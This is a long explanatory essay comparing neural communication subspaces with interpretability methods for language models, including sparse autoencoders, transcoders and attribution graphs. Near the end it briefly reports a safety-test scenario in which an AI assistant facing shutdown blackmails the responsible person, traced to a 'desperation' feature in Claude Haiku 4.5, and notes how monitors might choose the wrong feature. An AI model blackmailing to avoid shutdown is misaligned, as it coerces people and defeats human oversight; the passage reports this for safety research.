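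For comparison, the team used the same V1 neurons to predict a held-out group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 group in number and firing rates. The predictions were about equally good, explaining roughly 15% of the variability in V2 and 13% in the held-out V1 group. But predicting V2 took only 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity on average, while predicting the held-out V1 group took 3.5. By a separate measure, V2's own activity had 5.0 dimensions and the held-out V1 group's had 3.7, so the difference didn't arise because V2 activity was less complex. Semedo and colleagues called the few dimensions that predicted V2 a "communication subspace", and the rest of V1's activity private. The dimensions in which V1 fluctuated most were not the ones that best predicted V2, so V1's largest fluctuations would be a poor guide to what V2 receives.

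The estimate of about two dimensions is not exact, because it depends on the amount of data. With 100 presentations of each orientation instead of 400, the method found only about one dimension for either target. The comparison between V2 and V1 is more reliable than either number. The subspace also shifted somewhat with the stimulus. A subspace fitted on one orientation predicted activity for the perpendicular orientation about 75% as well as a subspace fitted on that orientation.

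Later work complicates the idea of a fixed channel. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, reported that signals going up the visual hierarchy use different activity patterns from signals coming back down. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area reliably influenced the other, but the set of neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. When the image shown to the mice predicted a reward, the higher area's influence on V1 changed even faster. These results support the idea of selective channels, and suggest that averaging over a whole second may blur several of them together.

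### Preparing to move without moving

Neurons in motor cortex become active while an animal waits to make a planned movement. Many of these neurons belong to areas that project to the spinal cord, so it is puzzling that the muscles stay still. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, gives the standard explanation that the waiting activity is a weaker version of the movement activity and stays below some threshold. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) proposed instead that its effects on the muscles cancel out.

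Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by ten spikes a second and the other falls by ten, the muscle receives the same total. Changes that leave the total the same lie in the muscle's null space. Kaufman and colleagues recorded from premotor and primary motor cortex in monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target. They identified the dimensions of neural activity that best predicted muscle activity during the reach, and found that activity during the wait stayed largely outside them.

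Their analysis used responses averaged over many trials, so it could not follow how cortex and muscle varied together on single reaches. It also estimated the muscle's weights from recordings. Lebedev argued that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found evidence against the model in the part of monkey cortex that controls smooth eye movements, where preparatory firing did predict the movement. They propose that this area sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion and does not command movement, so its activity can reach later stages without moving the eyes.

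Neural activity that does not affect the muscles can still matter elsewhere. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* found the same preparatory patterns before reaches that monkeys started on their own and before fast, nearly automatic ones. In the fast reaches, these patterns preceded the movement patterns by only a few tens of milliseconds. The paper proposes that they set the starting state of the network that then generates the movement commands. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) likewise describes such activity as essential to the overall computation. A null space is defined relative to a particular downstream target, so calling activity "null" without naming the target implies that it has no function, when it may have one.

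### Object categories in the visual system

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for a similar difference across much of the human brain. They used functional MRI scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who saw 92 objects in one and 118 in the other. They tested whether a linear classifier could decode an object's category, such as animate or inanimate, from each small cluster of voxels (the cubes into which a scan divides the brain).

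They then tested whether the same classifier predicted behaviour. A linear classifier draws a boundary through activation space, and an object far from the boundary is easy to classify. If the brain makes its decision in a similar way, people should categorise that object quickly. For each task, 50 other people sorted the pictures online, and the researchers correlated their reaction times with the objects' distances from the boundary.

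| Distinction | Voxels where decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 (animate objects only) |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 (animate objects only) |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 (faces only) |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154 (objects that were not food) |

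Animacy was decodable along the entire visual pathway for recognising objects and, in the second experiment, also in prefrontal cortex. The link with reaction times was strongest in later visual areas and absent in prefrontal cortex. The two experiments used different voxel sizes, so their voxel counts aren't comparable.

A missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information. The method assumes that distance from a linear boundary measures the strength of the evidence, but the brain may combine signals over larger regions or use them for another task, and the people in the scanner weren't categorising objects. Grootswagers and colleagues say that a correlation shows only that the information is in a suitable format, so the brain could use it but may not. Colourful objects, for instance, might be easy both to decode and to recognise, which could produce a correlation even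 if the brain didn't use the decoded information.

*Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2019) addressed one such confound, shape. Animals tend to differ in shape from inanimate objects, so the study used pictures in which shape and animacy varied independently. Reaction times still correlated with neural distance. This makes shape a less likely explanation of the earlier result but leaves the causal question open.

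### What recordings leave open

When V1 activity predicts V2 activity, V1 may be driving V2, V2 may be driving V1, or a third area may be driving both. Unrecorded neurons can also make the link between two areas look weaker than it is. Semedo's team simulated target neurons whose activity depended entirely on a source population, with no noise. They could predict 28% of the target's variability from 100 of 500 source neurons, but only 10% from 100 of 10,000. Similarly, a direction of V1 activity that looks private to V1 may influence V2 neurons that nobody recorded.

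Silencing an area, as Javadzadeh and Hofer did, shows that it affects another area, but not which pattern of activity had the effect, because silencing removes everything the area was sending. A finer experiment would shift V1 activity along one direction, leave the other directions unchanged, and compare V2's response with what it would have been on the same occasion without the shift. That comparison can't be made in a living brain, because the same occasion can't be repeated exactly.

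In an artificial network, an experimenter can run the same input twice, record every unit, and change one activation along a single direction between the runs. With path patching, they can send that change to one downstream component and not to the others. They can also calculate a component's null space from its weights instead of estimating it from correlations.

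## The case for describing activations as features

Researchers who describe activations as features have run many experiments of this kind on language models. They claim that features can be decoded from activations and are also the variables the network computes with, so changing a feature should predictably change what later layers do.

### What "linear" means

The view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that activations really are sums of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, $h = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah acknowledged that the team's earlier definition had conflated two claims, that every feature has a single direction and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks the second is much more important. It requires a network to represent two features at once by adding their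 vectors, and a stronger version of a feature by lengthening its vector without changing its direction.

A feature for the day of the week might occupy a plane, with midnight on Tuesday at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. That would break the first claim but not the second, because each point in the plane could still scale along its own direction and combine with other features by addition. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. But if addition and scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

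### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder finds feature directions without labels. A simple version computes the strengths of its dictionary directions as $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$. The two-number network from earlier, with $h = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, shows why training favours some directions over others. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never negative, usually zero and rarely nonzero together. When $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 0, $h$ is (3, 3). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs a strength of 3 for each, or 6 in total, while one with the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a single strength of 4.24. Both rebuild $h$ exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty on total strength. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the losses are 0.6 and 0.42. The same reasoning favours (0.71, −0.71) for $x_2$, so training moves the dictionary towards the directions of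 the two underlying variables.

Once it has these directions, the autoencoder can also recover both variables in the rare cases when both are active. For $h = (4, 2)$, the dot products are 4.24 and 1.41. Dividing them by the length of (1, 1) gives the correct values, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$.

The result depends on which variables occur together. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, the second number in $h$ would always be zero, and the single direction (1, 0) would be more efficient than two separate ones. The readers don't affect the result, so the autoencoder would find the direction of $x_2$ even if reader B didn't exist.

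Real dictionaries are far larger and still incomplete. Anthropic trained one with 13 million features on a version of its model Claude and found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops there. Olah estimated from such examples that the total number of features is at least a hundred times larger.

### Why a feature might also be a message

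Linearity matters to the dispute because a reader's first step is to take a dot product with $h$. A reader with weights $r$ receives

$$r \cdot h = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(r \cdot \phi_i)$$

Each feature separately contributes its strength times the dot product of its direction and the reader's weights. Reader A in the two-number network receives only $x_1$ because its weights have a dot product of 1 with the direction of $x_1$, (1, 1), and 0 with the direction of $x_2$, (1, −1).

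The best argument for the feature view is that if later layers read features, the message a layer receives consists of the features its weights pick up. Identifying those features correctly would describe both the code and the message, so no separate theory of communication would be needed.

The argument depends on having found the features that later layers read, and critics doubt that this has been done. It also uses those layers' weights, which are not part of a list of features. Leading researchers on this side accept that such a list is not enough. In a 2025 joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say that representations alone do not explain how a model does things, and that one must also describe the computations built on them. This makes the disagreement with people who start from communication smaller than it first appears. Both sides want to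 know which parts of the network read which activations, but those who favour features think they are the right units for the answer.

### From features to attribution graphs

Anthropic's method for finding these connections replaces the sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer along a direction called its encoder, and adds vectors called its decoders to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature is therefore a unit with inputs and outputs, as well as a direction that an observer can recognise.

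The transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. When the team replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for that model, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error terms that make up the difference at every layer and token position, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier in the network.

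An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the target's input responds to it. If both features are at the same token position, the direct part of $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of what the source writes, $d_s$, and the direction the target reads, $e_t$. If the source is at position $j$ and the target at position $i$, an attention head has to carry the information across. In the notation used earlier for attention heads, a path through one head contributes

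$$a_s \, A_{ij}\; e_t^{\top} W_O W_V \, d_s$$

For example, if the source has an activation of 3, the head gives the source's position half of its attention, and the product of the remaining factors is 0.4, then this path adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the target's input. The full edge is the sum over all such paths.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team prunes those that matter least to the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, with about a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour explained. They group similar features by hand and label the groups. Some labels describe the input, such as "Texas". Others describe an effect, such as "say Austin" for features that make the word "Austin" more likely, so the catalogue already includes some information about what features do.

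### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which the model might have memorised. In the other, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin" features.

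The researchers tested this in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" left "Texas" largely unchanged.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a successful ablation, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin". Later layers responded to the substitute as they would to a different state, which suggests that those layers use this part of the activation to determine whose capital to name. Substituting features for places that are not US states sometimes worked too,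 but required a stronger intervention.

Ameisen and colleagues obtained a similarly specific result for the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 did not fit this pattern, because it gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6.

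These interventions are crude. Lindsey and colleagues often set a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation, a value the features cannot take in normal operation. Their method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before the layer where the intervention ends, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the effect on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that their graphs assigned to the same pairs. When they made the same change to the corrected copy and to the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published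 cases come from those successes.

### Replications and improvements

The Texas step does not seem to be a product of Anthropic's transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the model's own MLP neurons and no learned dictionary. Their tracing method found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question. The 23 they picked out for their meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups Anthropic reported. Because they chose these neurons by their descriptions, the matching groups are weaker evidence than the interventions. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals, and changing five of the six groups changed its top answer.

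*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested 100 questions about US states and countries on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Another language model grouped the features, and 97 of the questions had a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling it raised that probability, even on questions that Gemma had first got wrong. This makes it much less likely that Dallas was a lucky example, although all 100 questions have the same two-step form.

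Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automatically label each group of neurons with two descriptions, one of the input tokens that drive it and one of the outputs it makes more or less likely. The second description covers effects on the final output but does not identify the components in between. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active transcoder features vary between layers. It scored 0.04 higher than a version with a fixed number per layer on the share of influence that runs from input to output entirely through features, with no error terms on the path. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also take images.

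Each of these graphs describes a single prompt. They also usually omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar names in Claude that suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model answers a question requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are off.

### What fixed attention leaves out

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ in the formula for a path through a head is a constant taken from the original run. The graph can therefore show what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed when they intervene on features, so these tests cannot reveal how features affect attention.

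The graphs made by Ameisen and colleagues sometimes omit the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show why the model picked that word over the others. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but does not show how the model determined that 1945, the date beside that letter, was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

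For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, a graph with fixed attention could likewise include the name that the last head copies, but not the effect of the repeated-name signal on where that head attends. A head's attention depends on a query and a key together, so for such signals the sum given earlier is not enough to show that naming features also describes messages.

Later work has partly filled this gap. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one from each of the two positions. They found that heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed those features from what the heads used to compute where to attend, the model produced generic aunts' names instead. The method does not yet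 automatically identify why a head did not attend to other positions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs from a team at Fudan University that include nodes for attention itself. The graphs use simpler units trained to replace the original heads.

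## Why features found in activations may not be what the network reads

Critics of sparse autoencoders argue that the features researchers find may not be the ones later layers read. The dictionary an autoencoder learns may include features of the activations, which explain how the activations vary, but miss features of the model, which the model's computations depend on.

Both notions can be stated in terms of short descriptions. Features of the activations let an observer write down the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with few connections and separate parts for separate jobs. The argument that they can differ has four steps:

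1. Activations are functions of the input, so they inherit statistical patterns from the data.
2. Real data contain far more patterns than a network of limited size can learn to use, so some patterns in its activations play no part in its computations.
3. A method that sees only the activations at one place cannot separate the patterns that later layers use from the ones they ignore.
4. Such a method may therefore return features of the activations that are not features of the model.

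Step 3 is hard to dispute. Two networks could produce identical activations at one layer and have different weights after it. An autoencoder trained on those activations would give both networks the same dictionary, which would be wrong for at least one of them if their later layers used different variables. How often this happens in practice is less clear, since training favours activations that later layers can easily use. Even the critics don't regard the argument as conclusive.

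### Patterns that come from the data

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes something from them. In its training data, every pair lies on one complicated curve, but none of the model's computations use this relationship between the numbers. The curve still appears in the activations. An autoencoder with enough directions will assign different directions to different parts of the curve, and an analyst could easily mistake these for something the model has learned.

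Experiments on untrained networks suggest that features found in activations may not be what the network reads. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights. They used many sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as those for trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the interpretable features must have come from the text and the architecture.

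However, similar scores don't mean that the dictionaries were similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared features from trained and randomised versions of the same models and found little similarity in how the features in each version related to one another. The small overlap could come from simple features in both dictionaries, such as ones that respond to a single token. The results from randomised networks are therefore better evidence against the usual scores than against the dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the scores. An autoencoder's loss levels off early in training, while its dictionary directions are still close to their random starting values.

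An obvious remedy is to change a feature and see whether the output changes. If strengthening the direction for one stretch of the curve doesn't change the output, the experimenter can discard that direction. But a direction that is only close to one the model uses will also have an effect. The experimenter also needs to know in advance what a genuine feature would do, as when Texas is replaced with California. Even a good test can't find features missing from the experimenter's list.

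Transcoders are trained on both an MLP's input and its output, but their features can still describe the input data rather than what the MLP computes. Suppose the inputs lie on a curve, and the MLP only rotates the plane that contains it. A transcoder could predict the MLP's output by assigning a feature to each stretch of the curve and writing out the rotated version. Its features would describe the curve, but the MLP would perform the same rotation on inputs that don't lie on a curve.

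### Dividing the activations in the wrong way

An autoencoder can also find a pattern that the network uses, but divide it up differently. For example, an autoencoder might cover a curve in a ten-dimensional space with 500 directions, each for a tiny stretch. The network might use only 100, widely spaced along most of the curve and closely spaced in a few places where small differences affect what later layers do. The activations alone don't show where those places are. GPT-2 small has a similar curve at its input, where autoencoders find a set of features for token positions.

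Combinations of properties cause a similar problem. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding a vector for the colour (red or blue) to a vector for the shape (square or circle), each of length one and at right angles to the other. To describe a red square, a dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two entries with a total strength of 2, while a dictionary with an entry for "red square" needs only that entry, with a strength of 1.41. The autoencoder's penalty on total strength therefore favours four combined entries, even though later layers read colour and shape separately.

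The penalty doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, separate entries would need six active directions and combined entries would need nine. In both cases, the penalty favours the sparser description. But a different network with the same activations might have a unit that responds only to red squares, and the combined entry would then be right.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that this kind of error does little harm. An analyst who sees that "red square" and "red circle" both feed the same later feature can add up their effects and work out what red does. Describing a network at several levels of detail can also be useful. Critics answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons, since they describe the activations perfectly and every feature direction is some combination of them. If analysts have to consult later layers to assemble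 the right features, they are still doing the main job the autoencoder was meant to do. That seems correct in principle, but combining two entries with readable labels is much easier than making sense of thousands of neurons. The problem is more serious the more combining an analyst has to do.

### What GPT-2 small's neurons pass on

The clearest case of unread activity is inside an MLP. Suppose ten neurons approximate the function $x^2$, and the MLP's output is a single weighted sum of their activations. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. Changes in the other nine directions are by-products of how the neurons compute the square. An autoencoder trained on the ten activations has no information about which direction affects the output.

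In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and the matrix $W_2$ turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A matrix with 768 rows can respond to at most 768 independent directions. Its null space therefore has at least

$$3072 - 768 = 2304$$

dimensions. If $n$ is the vector of neuron activations and $d$ is any vector in the null space, then $W_2 d = 0$, and so

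$$W_2(n + d) = W_2 n$$

Everything later in the network depends on these neurons only through $W_2$, so adding $d$ has no effect downstream. An attention head also has a null space, but other heads may read directions in it. Only $W_2$ reads the MLP's neurons, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activation space have no effect downstream.

This count doesn't show how much the neurons vary along those 2,304 dimensions. If they varied mostly along the other 768, an autoencoder would waste little of its dictionary. But its reconstruction loss treats errors in read and unread directions alike, so it may use part of its dictionary to represent activity that affects nothing.

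In 2023, one objection to training autoencoders on neuron activations was that these activations are only an implementation detail, and that the MLP's output would be a better target. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied that year, the autoencoder found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, including one for "the" in materials science. That feature makes more sense as a description of what the MLP passes on than as a category for a small model to recognise. It raises the probability of next words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", which often follow "the" in scientific papers.

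Training on the MLP's output takes $W_2$ into account, which removes the 2,304 unread dimensions, but it doesn't account for the components that read the residual stream afterwards. This hardly matters in a one-layer model, where the output goes almost directly to the next-token scores. In a deeper model, the output also affects later heads and MLPs, each of which may respond to different parts of it.

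Superposition would make the unread directions harder to spot. An MLP with 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and write the results to a stream with 10,000 dimensions. The groups of neurons would overlap, and the next layer might read only one direction in each group. An autoencoder could find many other directions that respond to inputs relevant to the group's function, so they would look meaningful even though the next layer doesn't read them. A transcoder could probably find the finished function later in the network, but it might need to combine many features to reproduce it.

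### One space with two sets of features

Sometimes no single dictionary of features can list the variables that every downstream circuit uses. For example, a language model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace that also has 50 directions for attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a particular mix of the attribute directions. Some circuits might read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others might read the attribute directions, perhaps to infer that any furry animal in the room could be a problem for someone with allergies.

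A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation $h$ is (0.8, 0.6). A unit that reads size receives 0.8, one that reads furriness receives 0.6, and one that reads "bear" receives 1. If a dictionary listed all three features at these strengths, their sum would be

$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.6\,(0, 1) + 1\,(0.8, 0.6) = (1.6,\; 1.2)$$

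which is twice $h$. Halving every strength would give the right total, but the strengths would no longer match what any unit receives.

The same thing happens in the larger model. With $c_i$ for the strengths of the animals and $c'_j$ for those of the attributes, either set alone accounts for the whole activation:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Here $f_i$ are the animal directions and $f'_j$ are the attribute directions. A dictionary of animals makes the circuits that look up facts about animals easy to follow, but a circuit that reads size has up to 1,000 small connections, one for each animal. A dictionary of attributes makes the size circuit simple, but each circuit that reads "elephant" has up to 50 connections.

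Neither dictionary loses any information, and the earlier formula for what a reader receives gives the right number with either one. The example is therefore consistent with a linear description of activations, but it undermines the further claim that one list can contain the variable each unit reads, at the strength that unit receives.

Some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and they are hard to recognise in a diagram that shows only attributes. One can still object that "elephant" is not a real feature of this model, because the model represents an elephant only through its attributes and could not fully distinguish it from a rabbit with exactly the same size, colour and fur. Adding 50 more dimensions with a random label for each animal would let the model tell such animals apart, but whoever is choosing a dictionary would probably still face the same problem.

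Further training could even leave two versions of "elephant" in the model. If the model learned a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, new circuits might read a direction that includes the score while older circuits kept reading the original one. A good catalogue of features would have to list both. All this is a thought experiment and doesn't show how often trained networks use two sets of features this way.

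### Variables that are not about the input

Labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly assumes that it represents some property of the input, but many variables in ordinary programs don't represent one. For example, a loop that repeats an operation ten times keeps a count that determines when the loop stops but corresponds to nothing in the data the program receives or returns. A network could have a direction for a variable like this, and an autoencoder might find it. The inputs that activate that direction most strongly might still seem unrelated to anyone who didn't know what procedure the variable belonged to.

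A feature's role can also be broader than its strongest examples suggest. In small Pythia models, a circuit tracks whether a noun is singular or plural across a relative clause. Some features in this circuit just carry this information, though their strongest examples in the whole dataset suggest something more specific.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation raises the possibility that there is no direction to find. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a value. It represents the rule tacitly if it reliably behaves as the rule requires, although no part of it stands for the rule. Dennett argued that not all representation can be explicit. If moving a knight in chess always required looking up a rule, applying that rule would require another rule, and so on without end.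 At some point the system must be built to act correctly without looking up a rule.

Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because it has searched thousands of positions and found that the first move leads to better ones. Some variable records the choice, and we can read some evaluations of positions from its network. But the reason for the choice may not be recorded anywhere, because it is spread over the whole search.

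AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program that calls a neural network, and it would be surprising to find a literal search like this inside a language model. The example shows only that a complete list of directions could leave something out. A network with no feature for something would also be hard to distinguish from one whose feature people can't interpret. If a mechanism had a clear function but couldn't be described in terms of directions, it would be good evidence against the feature view, although the view's defenders could respond by widening their definition of a feature.

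### Large signals and important ones

Even when every variable the network uses has a direction, some may be much easier to find than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of binary digits. The easy question required only a weighted sum of the digits, and the hard one required a complicated nonlinear function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer read both answers from the same activations in the same way. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in those activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

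Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and training this one on the hard question first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear function in several ways, each of which keeps different intermediate information. It can mix these methods, which spreads the signal over more dimensions.

Methods that look for large patterns therefore tend to find the easy answer and miss the hard one. Principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, grouped the activations clearly by the easy answer but showed little sign of the hard one. Comparisons between networks can also be misleading. A network that had learned to answer both questions looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. An autoencoder is likely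 to have a related bias, since leaving out a low-variance direction adds little to its reconstruction error.

Ignoring variance would not help, because many small signals are noise. In this network, the last layer has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the activations can affect them, and the layer's weights show exactly which directions those are. In a deeper layer, or in a brain, the units that read the activations are harder to identify.

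Interventions solve only part of the problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same methods that favour large signals. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others, making that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues still think analysing representations is useful, because the easy feature does affect the network's answers and researchers can find it without knowing in advance what to look for. But they doubt that such analysis can readily give a complete account.

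Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that would decrypt to the correct result for that step. In principle, a system could carry out any such computation without ever holding its variables in a form that a simple decoder could recover. This encryption is usually too slow for practical use, which may help explain why trained networks use more convenient formats.

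### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a small experiment that tests the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does. They asked a model the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Two of the active transcoder features seemed to be about green. Both responded to similar passages and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

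The connections to later features explained the difference. The feature that affected the answer fed various features for naming colours, including one that made the model say "green". The other mostly fed features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The team therefore predicted that this second feature would matter when the model was asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

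They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out that feature by ranking the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
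| Those passages and the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The team deliberately chose features that looked alike, so this doesn't show that such descriptions are uninformative in general. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the scores were still far from 0 even when Claude had all the information. But the result is consistent with the idea that knowing which components read a feature adds something to knowing what activates it.

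The difference could matter in safety tests. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to be about desperation, but only one of them led the model to blackmail when strengthened. Judging by their downstream features, that one seemed to be about acting on desperation and the others only about discussing it. Someone monitoring the model might easily have chosen the wrong feature.

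*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes each feature using the weights of the components it reads from and writes to, without running the model on any text. It calls the usual descriptions correlational, because they can't specify what would change in the computation if the feature were suppressed.

### A second code in the same activations

Another proposal, from *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), is that autoencoders miss something because activations contain both feature identity (which concepts are present) and feature integration (how they combine). For instance, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, but with "diagnosis" it suggests anxiety. On this view, a neuron that responds to several concepts may be computing something about their relationship, not just storing them in too little space.

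To test the idea, Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. An added component helped to rebuild each activation from the features' strengths, using both weighted sums of the strengths and products, which can represent the effect of two features together. Training the autoencoder and this component jointly reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%. The model's output distribution also stayed about twice as close to the original when the reconstructions replaced the real activations.

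Most of this improvement came from the weighted sums. The sums alone reduced the shift in the output distribution by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. An ordinary autoencoder already rebuilds activations from weighted sums, so the improvement is weak evidence for a second kind of code. Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might have learned some of these combinations as ordinary features.

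Some evidence suggests that the products capture something real. Changing one of the integration features affected formal and emotional words in a way that was not just the sum of two separate effects, though the statistical evidence was modest ($p = 0.027$). The features were hard to interpret, and their strongest examples were mostly words like "that" or closing brackets. The experiment covers only one layer of one model. More importantly, better reconstruction of an activation doesn't show that later units use the combinations involved.

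### Useful features that the network does not use

A dictionary can be useful without listing the network's own variables. Suppose a model sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes by reading colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with one feature for each type does not capture that separation. But if an analyst can confirm that the model behaves in much the same way on all pictures of the same type, testing four cases covers a great many pictures. Software testers divide up inputs for the same reason. Sometimes a feature for a single fact is the right level of description, because the model may have memorised that fact, such as a celebrity's date of birth.

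These features may give wrong predictions for new kinds of input. A yellow cube belongs to none of the four types, but a unit that reads shape would still respond to it as a cube. Case analysis is therefore safest when an analyst can check the cases directly and doesn't need to extend the description beyond them. The "green" features show that two cases can be activated by similar passages and still have different effects.

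### Decomposing the weights instead

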